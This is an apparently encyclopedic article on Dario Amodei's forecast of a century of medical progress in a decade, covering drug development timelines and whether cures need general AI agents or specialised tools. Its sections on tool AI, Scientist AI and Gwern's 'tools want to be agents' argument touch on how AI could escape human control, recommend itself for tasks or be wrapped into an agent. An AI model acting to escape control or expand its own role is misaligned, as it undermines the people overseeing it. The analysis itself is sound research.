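# Forecasts of a century of medical progress in a decade, and whether they depend on general AI agents

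## What the forecasts say

The compressed century is a forecast that within 5 to 10 years, artificial intelligence (AI) will deliver the biomedical progress that people would otherwise make in 50 to 100. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set it out most fully in an October 2024 essay. Heads of rival companies have made briefer forecasts of the same kind, and at least one writer outside the industry had the general idea some years earlier.

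The forecast is now part of the public argument for building very capable AI. How well it supports that argument depends partly on whether experiments, data and clinical trials would hold back even a very intelligent system. It also depends on whether the promised cures need general agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals across many fields and choose their own steps. Scientists might get many of the same cures from specialised tools, such as a program that predicts a protein's shape on request. Both questions depend on the exact wording of the forecast, and the short versions that people repeat differ a good deal from the original.

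### The forecast of October 2024

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that AI will let the world make the "progress that human biologists would have achieved over the next 50-100 years" in 5 to 10 years. That period begins when what he calls powerful AI arrives, a system smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields that can work alone for days or weeks and run in millions of copies. In 2024 he thought such a system could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, and he set that question aside. He dates his list of medical advances only once, when he imagines all of them happening 7 to 12 years after he wrote, between 2031 and 2036. He calls the AI timeline behind those years aggressive.

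The two ranges allow a speed-up of anywhere from fivefold (50 years of progress in 10) to twentyfold (100 years in 5). Both 50 years in 5 and 100 years in 10 are a tenfold speed-up, which is the minimum Amodei uses for the speed-up in biologists' most important discoveries.

Amodei's forecast, in its original form, concerns general agents. He has in mind a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through laboratory robots or human staff, and invents new methods of measurement. He writes that the most common misconception about his argument is to picture AI as a tool for analysing data. The forecast also describes a world in which everything goes right with AI, and most of his other public writing is about how it might go wrong.

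From this he derives a list of results.

| Area | What Amodei predicts | What he expects to remain |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Fast-evolving, drug-resistant strains; poverty may also keep some diseases alive in some places |
| Cancer | A fall of 95 percent or more in both deaths and new cases | Some rare and difficult cancers |
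| Genetic disease | Prevention of most cases through embryo screening; cures for most living patients through a safer successor to CRISPR, the gene-editing technique | Conditions that affect a large share of the body's cells |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means | Damage in people who already have the disease |
| Heart disease, diabetes, obesity, autoimmune disease | Better treatment | He gives no figure |
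| Mental illness | Cures for most of it, including depression, schizophrenia, addiction and post-traumatic stress | Possibly conditions rooted in the brain's structure, such as psychopathy |
| Ageing | A doubling of the human lifespan, to about 150 | Confirmation, which may come only later |
| Control over the body | Each person's full control over weight, appearance and reproduction | Unequal access |

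Amodei warns that the list is "not based on any rigorous methodology" and will almost certainly prove wrong in its details. He offers it to convey how radical a change he expects. Readers who quote the 95 percent figure as if it came from a model give it more authority than he does.

Some of the forecasts rest on trends that can be checked. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year for several decades, so human science is already on course to eliminate most cancer this century. After a hundred years at that pace, the death rate would be 0.98^100, or about 13 percent, of its starting value. That 87 percent drop can reasonably be called "most", but the 95 percent drop he predicts would take about 148 years. He also predicts a 95 percent drop in new cases, while the trend he cites covers only deaths. His cancer forecast therefore requires somewhat more than a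 century of progress at the present pace.

The lifespan entry has a different weakness. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, and Amodei calls a second doubling "on trend". He concedes that the first came largely from preventing deaths in childhood and that slowing ageing would take different interventions. In a footnote he adds that nobody may be able to tell within the 5 to 10 years whether the doubling has happened. He is surely right, because nobody could directly confirm that a treatment lets people live to 150 until someone reached that age. Until then, researchers would have to rely on biological markers of ageing that they do not yet trust.

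A more general difficulty is that the forecast measures AI against a century of unaided human research that nobody will ever observe. Amodei suggests picturing it through what medicine achieved in the twentieth century, or by asking what "10 CRISPRs and 50 CAR-Ts" would bring (in CAR-T therapy, doctors re-engineer a patient's own immune cells to attack a cancer). These comparisons give a sense of scale, but not a test that a sceptic and a believer could agree on in advance.

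### Forecasts by other people

The idea that AI could compress decades of scientific progress into a few years predates the essay. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, developed it in a 2021 series of blog posts called *The Most Important Century*. He described a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, meaning AI that can do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He said PASTA might be one system or several working together, so his forecast may not depend on a single general agent. He expected explosive progress in every field but did not estimate how many years of progress would fit into one. He gave transformative AI of this kind a better than 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036, about an even chance by 2060, and a two-in-three chance by 2100.

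William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, come closest to Amodei's numbers. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI able to take over research could drive a century of technological progress in a decade or less. They estimate that the total cognitive work AI can do is growing hundreds of times faster than human research effort, which grows by less than 5 percent a year. Once AI can stand in for human researchers, they argue, the combined effort will rise sharply. Their forecast covers all technology, including weapons and surveillance, and they wrote the paper to urge preparation. They include medicine among the benefits, but such rapid progress could still go very badly for the people living through it.

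Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, whose AlphaFold program predicts protein structures, and founded Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company. In an April 2025 interview on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, he said that designing a drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might cut that time to months or even weeks. When asked about an end to disease, he said he thought it was within reach, perhaps in the next decade or so. He named no threshold that AI must cross first. His proposed speedup applies to drug design, and a drug designed in a month would still have to go through trials in people. He did not explain the large step from faster design to the end of disease.

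The loosest forecast comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he wrote that if AI lets researchers do a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month, the rate of progress will obviously be very different. He presented these speed-ups, tenfold and 120-fold, as possibilities. He took them seriously because scientists already reported being two or three times more productive with AI, and because AI was starting to help build better AI. He was writing about research in general and did not promise specific cures.

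These forecasts all predict faster progress, but they are not independent estimates of the same quantity. Karnofsky, MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss science and technology as a whole, while Hassabis discusses drugs. Only Amodei predicts a set of medical results within a given number of years and under a stated condition. That makes his forecast the most worth testing, and its later history the most instructive.

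### How the forecast changed in 2026

In his long essays, Amodei kept the condition that powerful AI must come first. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay mainly about risks, he wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further, according to a passage reproduced in skybrian's link-blog post *Dario Amodei — The Adolescence of Technology*. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he thought powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws, the observed pattern of models improving as developers add computing power, held for "only a year or two longer". His expected start date for the decade of progress had moved later since 2024, when he thought it might be 2026, and he still treated it as in the future.

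The June essay is more careful about medicine than its predecessor and does not mention a century of progress. Amodei writes that nobody knows exactly how AI will accelerate biomedical innovation, but that it will probably produce more drug candidates, larger effects and fewer safety problems, candidates for diseases that no drug has yet treated successfully, and new kinds of therapy. He spends most of the passage on drug regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because he fears that without reform the new candidates will "jam or overload" a system built for a slower flow.

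According to SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026), Anthropic's head of life sciences said at an industry conference that the company aimed to compress the entire research and development timeline in the life sciences by a factor of ten. This resembles the forecast in Amodei's essay but is a stronger claim. Amodei forecast ten times as much progress in a given period, which could come from running many more projects side by side, each as slow as before, whereas a timeline ten times shorter means that each project finishes in a tenth of the time.

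In August, Amodei wrote a long post on X about public distrust of AI. In the central passage, which Willison (2026) quotes, he acknowledged that saying AI will cure cancer is now "more a cliche than it is inspiring", that most people think it deceptive, and that only actually curing cancer would persuade them. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he also accepted as the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, that they had not yet delivered on their big promises. He hoped for incredible results in the coming years and "early glimmers" in the coming months. Axios' *AI turns to health care for an image fix* (2026) reports these hopes alongside the industry's need for better public relations before its stock market listings.

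Amodei returned to his larger forecast before the end of August. The News International's *Anthropic’s CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (2026), published on 28 August, reports a post in which he said AI could help cure most human diseases within the next five to ten years. The article mentions advanced AI in passing but does not make the forecast depend on it. On 23 September he returned to the subject while sharing the news that Claude had helped find a possible new gene-editing mechanism. *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026), from the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网), reports him saying that curing most diseases in 5 to 10 years sounds hard to believe but is possible if AI can be applied at every stage of biomedical research and development. That condition concerns how widely laboratories and companies use AI, not how capable the AI must be. The headline and summary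 of Mion's *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026) leave it out.

In an earlier interview with *60 Minutes*, Amodei said that AI able to work with the best scientists might make medical progress ten times faster and so fit the whole century's advances into 5 to 10 years, as the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) recalled in *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言：癌症、心脏病等重大疾病或在10年内成为历史* (2026). This is an intermediate version of the forecast. It still sets a threshold for the AI's ability, but a lower one, since the AI has to work with leading scientists rather than outdo them.

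The most widely seen version of the forecast appeared on 10 November 2026, in the video with which Anthropic began marketing its shares to investors. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the speaker's prediction that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness will become "relics of the past", he thinks in under ten years. He added that humanity can enter an age of miracles "if we do this right", meaning if we manage the risks of AI and keep society's trust. Powerful AI is not a condition, and the ten years now run from the date of the video. The founders' letter to the same investors is milder, saying that AI will "potentially" cure such diseases and giving no date. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called the ten-year timetable impossible.

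Amodei's new statement in the video is compatible with his 2024 essay, but it relies on an unstated assumption that powerful AI will arrive early. It also excludes the slower end of the essay's range, which is 5 to 10 years for the compressed century once powerful AI arrives. For the new statement to hold, the wait for powerful AI and the compressed century must together take less than 10 years from November 2026. If powerful AI is one year away, the compressed century must take less than 9 years; if it is two years away, less than 8. If it is more than five years away, even the essay's shortest estimate of 5 years is too long.

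The promised results have also grown. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* compared the two lists and found that the essay had set a narrower aim for each of the four diseases. The essay predicted that some cancers would persist, that existing Alzheimer's damage might be very hard to reverse, and that heart disease treatment would improve. The phrase "relics of the past" replaces these separate aims with a single claim, which is new and much larger for heart disease in particular.

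Some public discussion still includes the condition. Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*, for instance, attributes the acceleration to powerful AI. Amodei's own statements show a fairly clear pattern. He includes the condition when he has several thousand words, but tends to leave it out when he has only a few sentences. He need not mean to mislead anyone, since a forecast with conditions is harder to turn into a slogan. But an investor who has seen only the video has heard a forecast of when the progress will happen, while a reader of the essay has learned what Amodei expects to happen if powerful AI is invented.

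### How a medicine is made

However the decade is counted, most of the promised cures have to go through ordinary drug development, so it matters what that involves and how long it takes.

Researchers begin with a target, usually a protein whose activity they believe drives the disease. Statins, a common type of cholesterol-lowering drug, target an enzyme that the liver uses to make cholesterol. Chemists or biologists then look for a candidate molecule that acts on the target. They may screen very large numbers of compounds, pick a few that bind to the target, and alter these step by step until one is potent, reaches the right tissue and seems unlikely to be toxic. Next they test the candidate in cells and animals to learn what it does in a living body and at what dose it becomes harmful. For many diseases, these tests have poor predictive validity, meaning that they don't predict results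 in people well.

Trials in people follow, normally in three phases. Phase 1 mostly tests safety and dose. In phase 2, doctors give the drug to patients and look for the first signs that it works. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or existing treatment in a much larger group, usually assigning patients at random. A regulator then reviews the evidence and decides whether the company may sell the drug.

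Much of a trial's time is spent waiting for the endpoint, the outcome that the trial measures. Statins lower cholesterol within weeks, but Scandinavian researchers in the 1990s had to follow 4,444 patients for a median of more than five years to show that simvastatin, an early statin, also prevented deaths. Cholesterol here is a surrogate endpoint, a marker that doctors can measure early in place of the outcome that matters to the patient.

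The most widely used figures on how long clinical development takes and how often it succeeds come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), which the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade association, produced with two data firms.

| Stage | Typical number of people | Average length | Chance of passing to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
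| Phase 1 | A few dozen, often healthy volunteers | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Several hundred to several thousand patients | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulator's review | None | 1.3 years | 91% |

A candidate has to pass every stage, so the chances multiply: 0.52 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91 is about 0.08. About eight of every hundred candidates that enter human trials reach the market. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and one of the people Amodei thanks for comments on his June essay, gives the same figure. He sees room for AI to raise it to 16 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*.

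A doubling would have to come from phase 2, the only stage in the table with a success rate below 50 percent. The rates for the other stages are already 52, 58 and 91 percent. In phase 2, researchers commonly find that a drug does what its designers intended but patients get no better, because the target was the wrong one. Narasimhan calls knowing whether a target is right for a given disease the biggest remaining challenge.

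Estimates of the total time vary. The stages in the table add up to 10.5 years. Amodei says a candidate takes 7 to 8 years to pass through the American or European regulatory pipeline, and OpenAI says clinical trials average nearly 7.5 years. These estimates probably start and stop at different points. None of them includes the search for a target and a candidate, which adds several more years. Narasimhan thinks new tools could sharply shorten the parts of development that make up about 40 percent of the total time, but that the time animals, cells and patients need will hardly shrink. He estimates a future total of seven or eight years, which implies a present total of no more than about twelve or thirteen.

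OpenAI adds that the cost of developing a drug doubles roughly every nine years. Forecasters seldom mention that this makes "a century of progress" ambiguous. The FDA approves about fifty new drugs a year. A century at that pace is 5,000 drugs, and fitting them into a decade would mean 500 a year. But if costs kept doubling every nine years and budgets stayed flat, yearly approvals would halve every nine years, and researchers working without AI would produce only about 650 drugs in the next century, or thirteen years' worth at today's rate. AI could match that in a decade with 65 approvals a year. Budgets have in fact grown, and projecting such a trend over a hundred years is unreliable. Still, "a century of progress" could mean a tenfold increase in yearly approvals or a modest one, depending on how much progress one thinks people would have made without AI.

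A forecast with a deadline is constrained more by how long each drug takes to emerge (latency) than by how many emerge per year (throughput). At average speed, a candidate that entered phase 1 on the day powerful AI arrived would reach patients after ten and a half years, slightly later than Amodei's forecast allows, and one that the AI still had to invent would arrive even later. Amodei answers that very effective drugs get through much faster. He cites the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19, which regulators approved in nine months, and considers a delay of about one year from start to finish compatible with his forecast. The forecast of a compressed century therefore includes the prediction that AI will find drugs good enough to cut a decade of testing to about a year.

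## What counts as a general agent and what counts as a tool

Amodei expects drugs that good to come from powerful AI, which he defines by a list of six abilities. He repeated the list in *The Adolescence of Technology*, so the same definition covers both the system he expects to cure diseases and the one he fears could take over the world. The definition is demanding. A system could have only some of the six abilities, and medicine may not need them all.

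### The six parts of the definition

| What powerful AI can do | Property | Place in the argument about biology |
|---|---|---|
| Outdo Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing | Breadth and superhuman skill | Essential for the sciences; literary talent plays no part |
| Use a computer as a person does, with text, sound, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet | Autonomy | Useful for ordering materials and directing staff |
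| Work alone for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary | Autonomy | Assumed more than argued for |
| Control laboratory equipment and robots through a computer | Autonomy | Useful, though people could do the same work |
| Take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed | Quantity | Hardly used, since experiments set the pace |
| Run as millions of copies, which work separately or together | Quantity | Essential for running many projects at once |

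The list combines three properties that can occur separately. Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do, autonomy is how much it decides and does without a person, and superhuman skill means doing a task better than the best people. AlphaFold predicts protein structures far better than any chemist but can do little else. A chatbot can discuss almost any branch of medicine but does nothing until someone types a question. A driverless car makes its own decisions, but only about driving. Speed and the number of copies affect only how much work gets done, so a hospital could run a million copies of a program that reads X-rays without making it any more of an agent.

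Amodei's argument about biology relies mainly on the skill and number of researchers. He believes that a few major discoveries drive most of the progress, and that many more talented researchers would make them much faster. The argument also requires broad knowledge, because he expects some discoveries to come from connecting facts that now lie in separate specialities. But a system that knew all of biology, chemistry and medicine would be enough, even if it were bad at unrelated tasks such as writing novels. Speed of thought matters less. He concedes that faster thinking doesn't speed up biological processes in cells and animals, and his tenfold estimate rests on having more and better researchers.

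The premise about talented researchers does not require autonomy. An AI could suggest a new way to edit genes in answer to a question, and people could develop it. The need for autonomy comes from the number of copies. If each of a million copies had to wait for a scientist's instructions every hour, there would not be enough scientists to instruct them. Autonomy therefore affects how many projects can run at once more than the quality of each project's ideas.

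Human-like computer access might also turn out to be replaceable. Biologists keep much of their data on websites designed for people to click through, each with its own unwritten conventions, and Anthropic's *Agents in biology* describes how hard it is to make AI work with them. An AI that used a mouse as well as a person does could go through the menus. But programmers have long written software packages, such as Biopython, that fetch the data directly, and a much less general system could use those.

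### The virtual biologist

Many biologists expect less from AI than Amodei does. He reports that they usually object that AI can analyse data better but cannot produce more data or improve its quality ("Garbage in, garbage out"). He replies that they have the wrong kind of system in mind. The virtual biologist he envisions would decide what data to collect and get people to collect it, much as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students.

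This is a good answer to the objection about data, but it establishes less than he seems to want. If he is right, AI has to contribute to every stage of research, including the choice of experiments, but it does not follow that AI has to choose them alone. A scientist could ask a program for the most informative next experiment and then decide whether to run it.

Amodei also gives specialised tools a fairly large role in the essay. He offers AlphaFold and AlphaProteo, a related program that designs proteins, as a proof of principle, while admitting that each is a narrow tool in a narrow domain. In a footnote he lists discoveries that a general AI might make, starting with better tools of the same kind. A sceptic could fairly reply that this evidence supports the case for specialised tools, and that Amodei is extrapolating from them to a general system.

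Some journalists attribute a more extreme view to Amodei. In *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, Demsas (2026) writes that Amodei's talk of curing cancer relies on recursive self-improvement, in which each model trains a better one until the result can solve everything. Amodei's 2024 essay does not depend on that. He thinks AI will probably help build better AI, but he expects the effect to be smaller than people imagine because experiments and other outside limits will still slow research.

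### From tool to agent in five steps

Several kinds of system lie between a program that reads scans and a virtual biologist. They differ mostly in which decisions people keep for themselves.

| Kind of system | Example | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| A model for one task | Software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram | Whom to scan, and what to do about the result |
| A general model that answers questions | A chatbot that explains the possible treatments for a rare cancer | What to ask, and whether to act on the answer |
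| A general model that runs a workflow a scientist has set | An agent that labels the cells in a thousand tissue samples and drafts a report | The research question and the procedure |
| An agent that picks its own research questions | An agent with the task of reducing deaths from pancreatic cancer, which chooses a protein to study and orders the experiments | The broad aim, the budget and the limits |
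| A large population of such agents | A million agents that divide the major diseases among themselves and share results | The overall aims and the total budget |

Examples of the simpler systems are easy to find. Demsas cites MASAI, a Swedish trial in which AI software for reading mammograms contributed to a 12 percent fall in interval cancers, those found between screenings. She also retells a story shared by Greg Brockman of OpenAI about a man who used ChatGPT while treating his dog's cancer with a personalised vaccine. ChatGPT helped him find the right people, machines and techniques, but it did not make the vaccine. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) reports that the two American research institutes use agents built on Claude for analysis, annotation and coordination, work that can otherwise make a project take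 years.

Systems that choose their own questions are rarer. The Virtual Lab, which the Stanford scientist James Zou discusses in The Cognitive Revolution's *Breakthroughs in AI for Biology*, comes close. In it, an AI "professor" leads a team of AI researchers with minimal human oversight, although a person still sets the project. Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is at the general-agent end of the range.

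The most important change comes when the AI begins to choose the research question. Until then, a scientist decides what is worth finding out, however much of the work the AI does. After that, people can still set a budget and forbid certain experiments, but they may not learn what the research was about until they read the results.

This table does not use skill to separate agents from tools. An AI that reads mammograms might beat every radiologist and still be a tool, while an agent that picks its own research questions might pick foolish ones. So a brilliant result is not, by itself, evidence that the AI behind it was an agent.

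### Designs that limit autonomy on purpose

If ability doesn't require autonomy, developers could try to build capable AI that doesn't act autonomously. Karnofsky (2012) proposed this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, under the name "tool AI", nine years before he wrote about PASTA. He was criticising the institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of AI and, he thought, assumed that advanced AI would be an agent.

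Karnofsky's model for a tool was Google Maps, which scores many possible routes, shows the best one, and leaves the driving to the user. In his account, both a tool and an agent first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, whereas the agent carries out A. In medicine, D might be the results of past trials, P the chance of shrinking a tumour, and A the use of a particular compound. The tool would print a ranked list of compounds with the reasons for the ranking, while the agent would order the top one and arrange the trial.

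Karnofsky's tool could be as broad as any agent. He thought even an AI with general intelligence could run as a tool, because he saw weighing options and acting on them as separate steps. Some critics objected that a capable AI has to collect data, which is already a kind of action. He answered that a tool could treat its data as fixed and explain what further data would help. People could let it collect some kinds of data without asking, one field at a time, once experience had shown that this worked as intended.

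The online post *Tools want to become agents* describes how an AI might recommend itself for a task when someone asks it only for the best plan. The best plan makes good use of everything the person controls, and the most powerful thing they control may be the AI. The person can refuse to let the AI carry out the plan, but may then have to accept a worse one.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes that general capability could come from a collection of AI systems instead of a single one. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, called this model Comprehensive AI Services. Research and development consists of many tasks, and AI can automate them one by one. In drug discovery, one service might design molecules, another predict which of them are toxic, and a third plan how to make them. Another service would develop new services. Drexler wrote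 in his slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) that "Automated service development is general intelligence," since chemists who needed a service that did not yet exist could have it made.

Drexler treats agents as one kind of product among many, useful for some jobs but not needed to drive progress. He also says human control need not slow research, because people can guide and monitor a fast process without taking part in every step. However, he makes that claim about basic research on AI technology, and says that applications in the outside world, which would clearly include medical trials, raise different concerns.

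Four years after publishing *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler judged that his framework fitted the facts quite well, even though large language models had turned out very differently from anything he had anticipated. These models fit the framework a little awkwardly, since one model now does many jobs that might have gone to separate services.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, try to design AI without goals. They describe three "pillars" of agency, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it, affordances are the actions open to a system, and goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, may be very intelligent but have no affordances. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs all three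 pillars to escape human control in the ways they fear, so removing one would prevent most of the danger.

The proposed system, Scientist AI, would have plenty of intelligence but no goals, and it could act only by answering questions. A "world model" would generate theories that might explain the observations, and an "inference machine" would use those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. The world model determines one correct probability for each pair of question and answer, so an ideally trained system would have no freedom to choose an answer for its effect on the reader. A real system would only approximate this.

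Bengio and colleagues argue that such probabilities are enough to design experiments. The usual method is to choose the experiment expected to change one's beliefs the most. Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely, and a test on mice would come out positive 90 percent of the time under one theory and 10 percent under the other. Either result would raise the probability of one theory from 50 to 90 percent. A test on cells with rates of 60 and 40 percent would raise it only to 60 percent. On average, the mouse test yields about 0.53 bits of information and the cell test about 0.03. A program can do this calculation without wanting either theory to be true, and a scientist can then decide whether the better test is worth its cost.

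Bengio and colleagues admit that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent should do to reach some goal, having other software carry out the answer, and feeding back what happened. They propose that a second copy of the system should screen questions and answers for harm, and they add that technical measures will not be enough without laws and treaties. Their paper is a research plan, so it cannot show how many discoveries such a system would make compared with an agent.

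### Why tools may turn into agents

All three designs depend on people being content with AI systems that are less autonomous than they could be. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that people won't be, because agents will be more economical and more intelligent than tools.

Gwern's economic argument is that the person becomes the bottleneck. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, a faster program can at most double the speed of those decisions while the supervisor stays. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where human players use chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. Later the programs did most of the playing, and people chose among moves suggested by several programs. From around 2007, Gwern writes, human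 mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

Gwern's argument about intelligence is that a system learns more efficiently if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a biologist wants to know the dose at which a compound starts to kill cells, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing evenly spaced doses would take about a thousand tests. A program that picks each dose after seeing the last result can halve the remaining range every time, so if the results are clear-cut it needs only about ten tests, since 2^10 is 1,024. Gwern cites theoretical results of this kind. He also points to the Go program AlphaGo, which reached professional level by predicting human moves and became superhuman by playing against itself. Finally, he gives a short proof that an agent can do anything a tool can, because it can always choose not to act, and can do better where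 acting helps.

The economic argument is persuasive for trading but weaker for medicine. If an experiment takes three weeks and a scientist takes one day to approve the next, removing the scientist saves one day in 22, or less than 5 percent. The scientist would seriously slow the work only if hundreds of experiments were waiting for approval. That could well happen if AI produces ideas as quickly as Amodei expects, although another program could sort the proposals so that the scientist reads only the best.

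As for learning, the ten well-chosen tests have to run one after another, which takes ten weeks at a week each. A laboratory with enough equipment could run all thousand at once and finish in one week. More importantly, the program that chooses the doses needs only a few lines of code and can choose nothing else. Many of Gwern's examples are similar. A program that selects its own training images, or decides how long to work on a hard case, makes choices, but it is far from being a virtual biologist. Scientists could allow nearly all of these choices under Karnofsky's rule of granting autonomy one field at a time.

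As Gwern states, the proof requires that the agent has learned when acting does not help. It also leaves out the consequences of an agent's mistakes and the work of checking its actions. Drexler would add that AI creates value by performing particular services, so customers have little to gain from a single agent that performs them all.

Gwern's essay has held up well, however, as a prediction of what companies would build. Bengio and colleagues, who oppose the trend, describe the leading companies as increasingly focused on general agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, attributes the trend to user demand, which makes building agents a sensible business decision. It adds that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not its developers intend this.

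But companies may build agents for reasons that have little to do with medicine. They can sell agents that write software or run an office, and would do so even if no agent ever discovered a drug. Gwern gives good reasons to expect general agents to exist, but those reasons don't show that the promised cures depend on them.

### When an agent calls a tool

Some systems that biologists now use are both general agents and tools. *A Research Agent for All Biology* describes one of them, Biomni, which Huang and colleagues at Stanford and several other institutions built. They gathered tools, software packages and databases and gave them to an agent based on Claude 4 Sonnet, a general language model. The agent uses them to answer questions, propose hypotheses, design procedures and analyse data.

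Suppose a scientist asks a general model why a mutation causes a disease. The model works out that the mutation may change a protein's shape, calls a specialised program to predict the new shape, and uses the result to recommend an experiment. If this eventually leads to a cure, it is not obvious whether the general model or the specialised program produced it.

One way to decide is to imagine the work with each part missing. The language model would probably have had to guess at the shape without the specialised program. The scientist could have run that program herself without the language model, as many biologists do, and would have lost some time. This suggests that the agent only saved her the labour of using a tool that supplied the ability. If the prediction had been routine and the hard part had been suspecting that protein in the first place, the language model's breadth would have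 mattered most. Even then, the scientist might have got the same idea by asking a chatbot.

General agents and tools can also combine over a longer period. An agent might design a new specialised model, as Amodei suggests in his footnote about better tools. Scientists might then use that model for years with no agent involved. His definition also allows for groups of copies that developers have fine-tuned for particular tasks. A country of geniuses made up of such specialists could look much like Drexler's collection of services, except that the geniuses would need far less direction. When AI contributes to a cure, it is therefore more informative to ask which parts of the work a scientist with good tools could not have directed than to ask whether the AI was narrow or general.

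## The argument that more intelligence means ten times the discoveries

Amodei expects intelligence to help biology most in the invention of new research techniques. His tenfold speed-up rests on an argument about how people invent them, which has four premises:

1. A few major discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are broad techniques for measuring living things or altering them precisely.
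2. They come no faster because talented, creative researchers are scarce.
3. Many of them, perhaps most, don't depend on one another, so researchers can work on many at once.
4. Powerful AI will supply the missing talent.

Amodei concludes from these premises that AI could make major discoveries at least ten times as often. His examples include CRISPR, advanced microscopes, cheap genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and optogenetics, a way to make a neuron fire by shining light on it. He also counts a few ideas, such as the germ theory of disease.

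### From one discovery a year to ten

If AI raises the number of major discoveries from one a year to ten, there would be 50 in five years and 100 in ten. Without AI, people would need 50 years and 100 years to make as many.

This result requires major discoveries to drive nearly all progress, not just "more than half" of it. Suppose they drive exactly half, and the other half continues at its old pace. Ten years would then bring 50 years' worth of progress from the major discoveries and 5 years' worth from everything else, a speed-up of five and a half times, which is barely inside the slow end of the forecast. To close the gap, Amodei adds that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the major discoveries. This is plausible for laboratory science, where a better microscope helps thousands of researchers, but less so for medicine as a whole. The decline of smoking, for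 instance, has prevented many cancer deaths without any new technique.

Amodei estimated his figures rather than counting discoveries, and he hedges both the rate and the share, with "perhaps" and "arguably". Some of his examples are whole families of inventions, and counting microscopy as one discovery would give a lower rate than counting each kind of microscope. The tenfold ratio doesn't depend on the starting rate, but it requires many discoveries to be within reach. Amodei believes scientists could make hundreds of them if they were smarter and better at connecting what biologists already know.

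The premise that discoveries are independent of one another is partly right. Markov Bio calculates in a 2022 essay that the price of DNA sequencing fell almost a hundredfold in twelve years. Meanwhile, biologists learned to use sequencers to read much more than genomes, including which genes are active in a single cell. These methods could hardly have spread before sequencing became cheap, so they are an example of serial dependence. But once it was cheap, separate groups developed many of them in parallel.

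Amodei doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in a single year, although he is open to the idea of 1,000 years' worth in 5 to 10. One reason is serial dependence, meaning that some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones. The other is that experiments and new equipment take time, and researchers need some number of attempts to learn what they can't deduce. Suppose a new technique takes five rounds of experiments, each lasting four months. AI could start a thousand such projects on the same day, but none would finish for 20 months, so the first year would produce nothing. Ten years would be long enough to finish all thousand, and to complete six projects in a row, each building on the last. With these numbers, a century of progress fits into a decade only if its longest chain of dependent discoveries is no more than six discoveries long. Amodei gives no estimate of how long the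 real chains are.

### Why the same people make several discoveries

Amodei begins his case that talent is scarce by observing that very few researchers make the major discoveries, and that the same people often make several. He takes this as a sign that discoveries depend on skill. If they came from random search, he reasons, slow experiments might be what limits progress in biology.

Pure luck would produce few repeat winners. If 100 major discoveries were spread at random among 10,000 laboratories, each equally likely to make them, the expected number of pairs of discoveries from the same laboratory would be about 0.5. Even a handful of repeats would be hard to explain by luck alone.

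But the laboratories don't have equal resources. A scientist who makes one great discovery gets more money, better equipment and her pick of students, so her chance of a second rises even if her talent was never exceptional. Success also attracts attention, so the best-known scientists are a biased sample. Jack Scannell, in *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, compares drug research to a lottery in which companies become well known after a win and then tend to fall back to the industry's average. Individual scientists may well be more consistent than companies.

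AI can copy only some of what makes a leading laboratory successful. If the laboratory succeeds because of good judgement, a million copies of an AI system with good judgement could achieve a great deal. But if its success also depends on a well-equipped building and a generous budget, somebody has to provide those as well.

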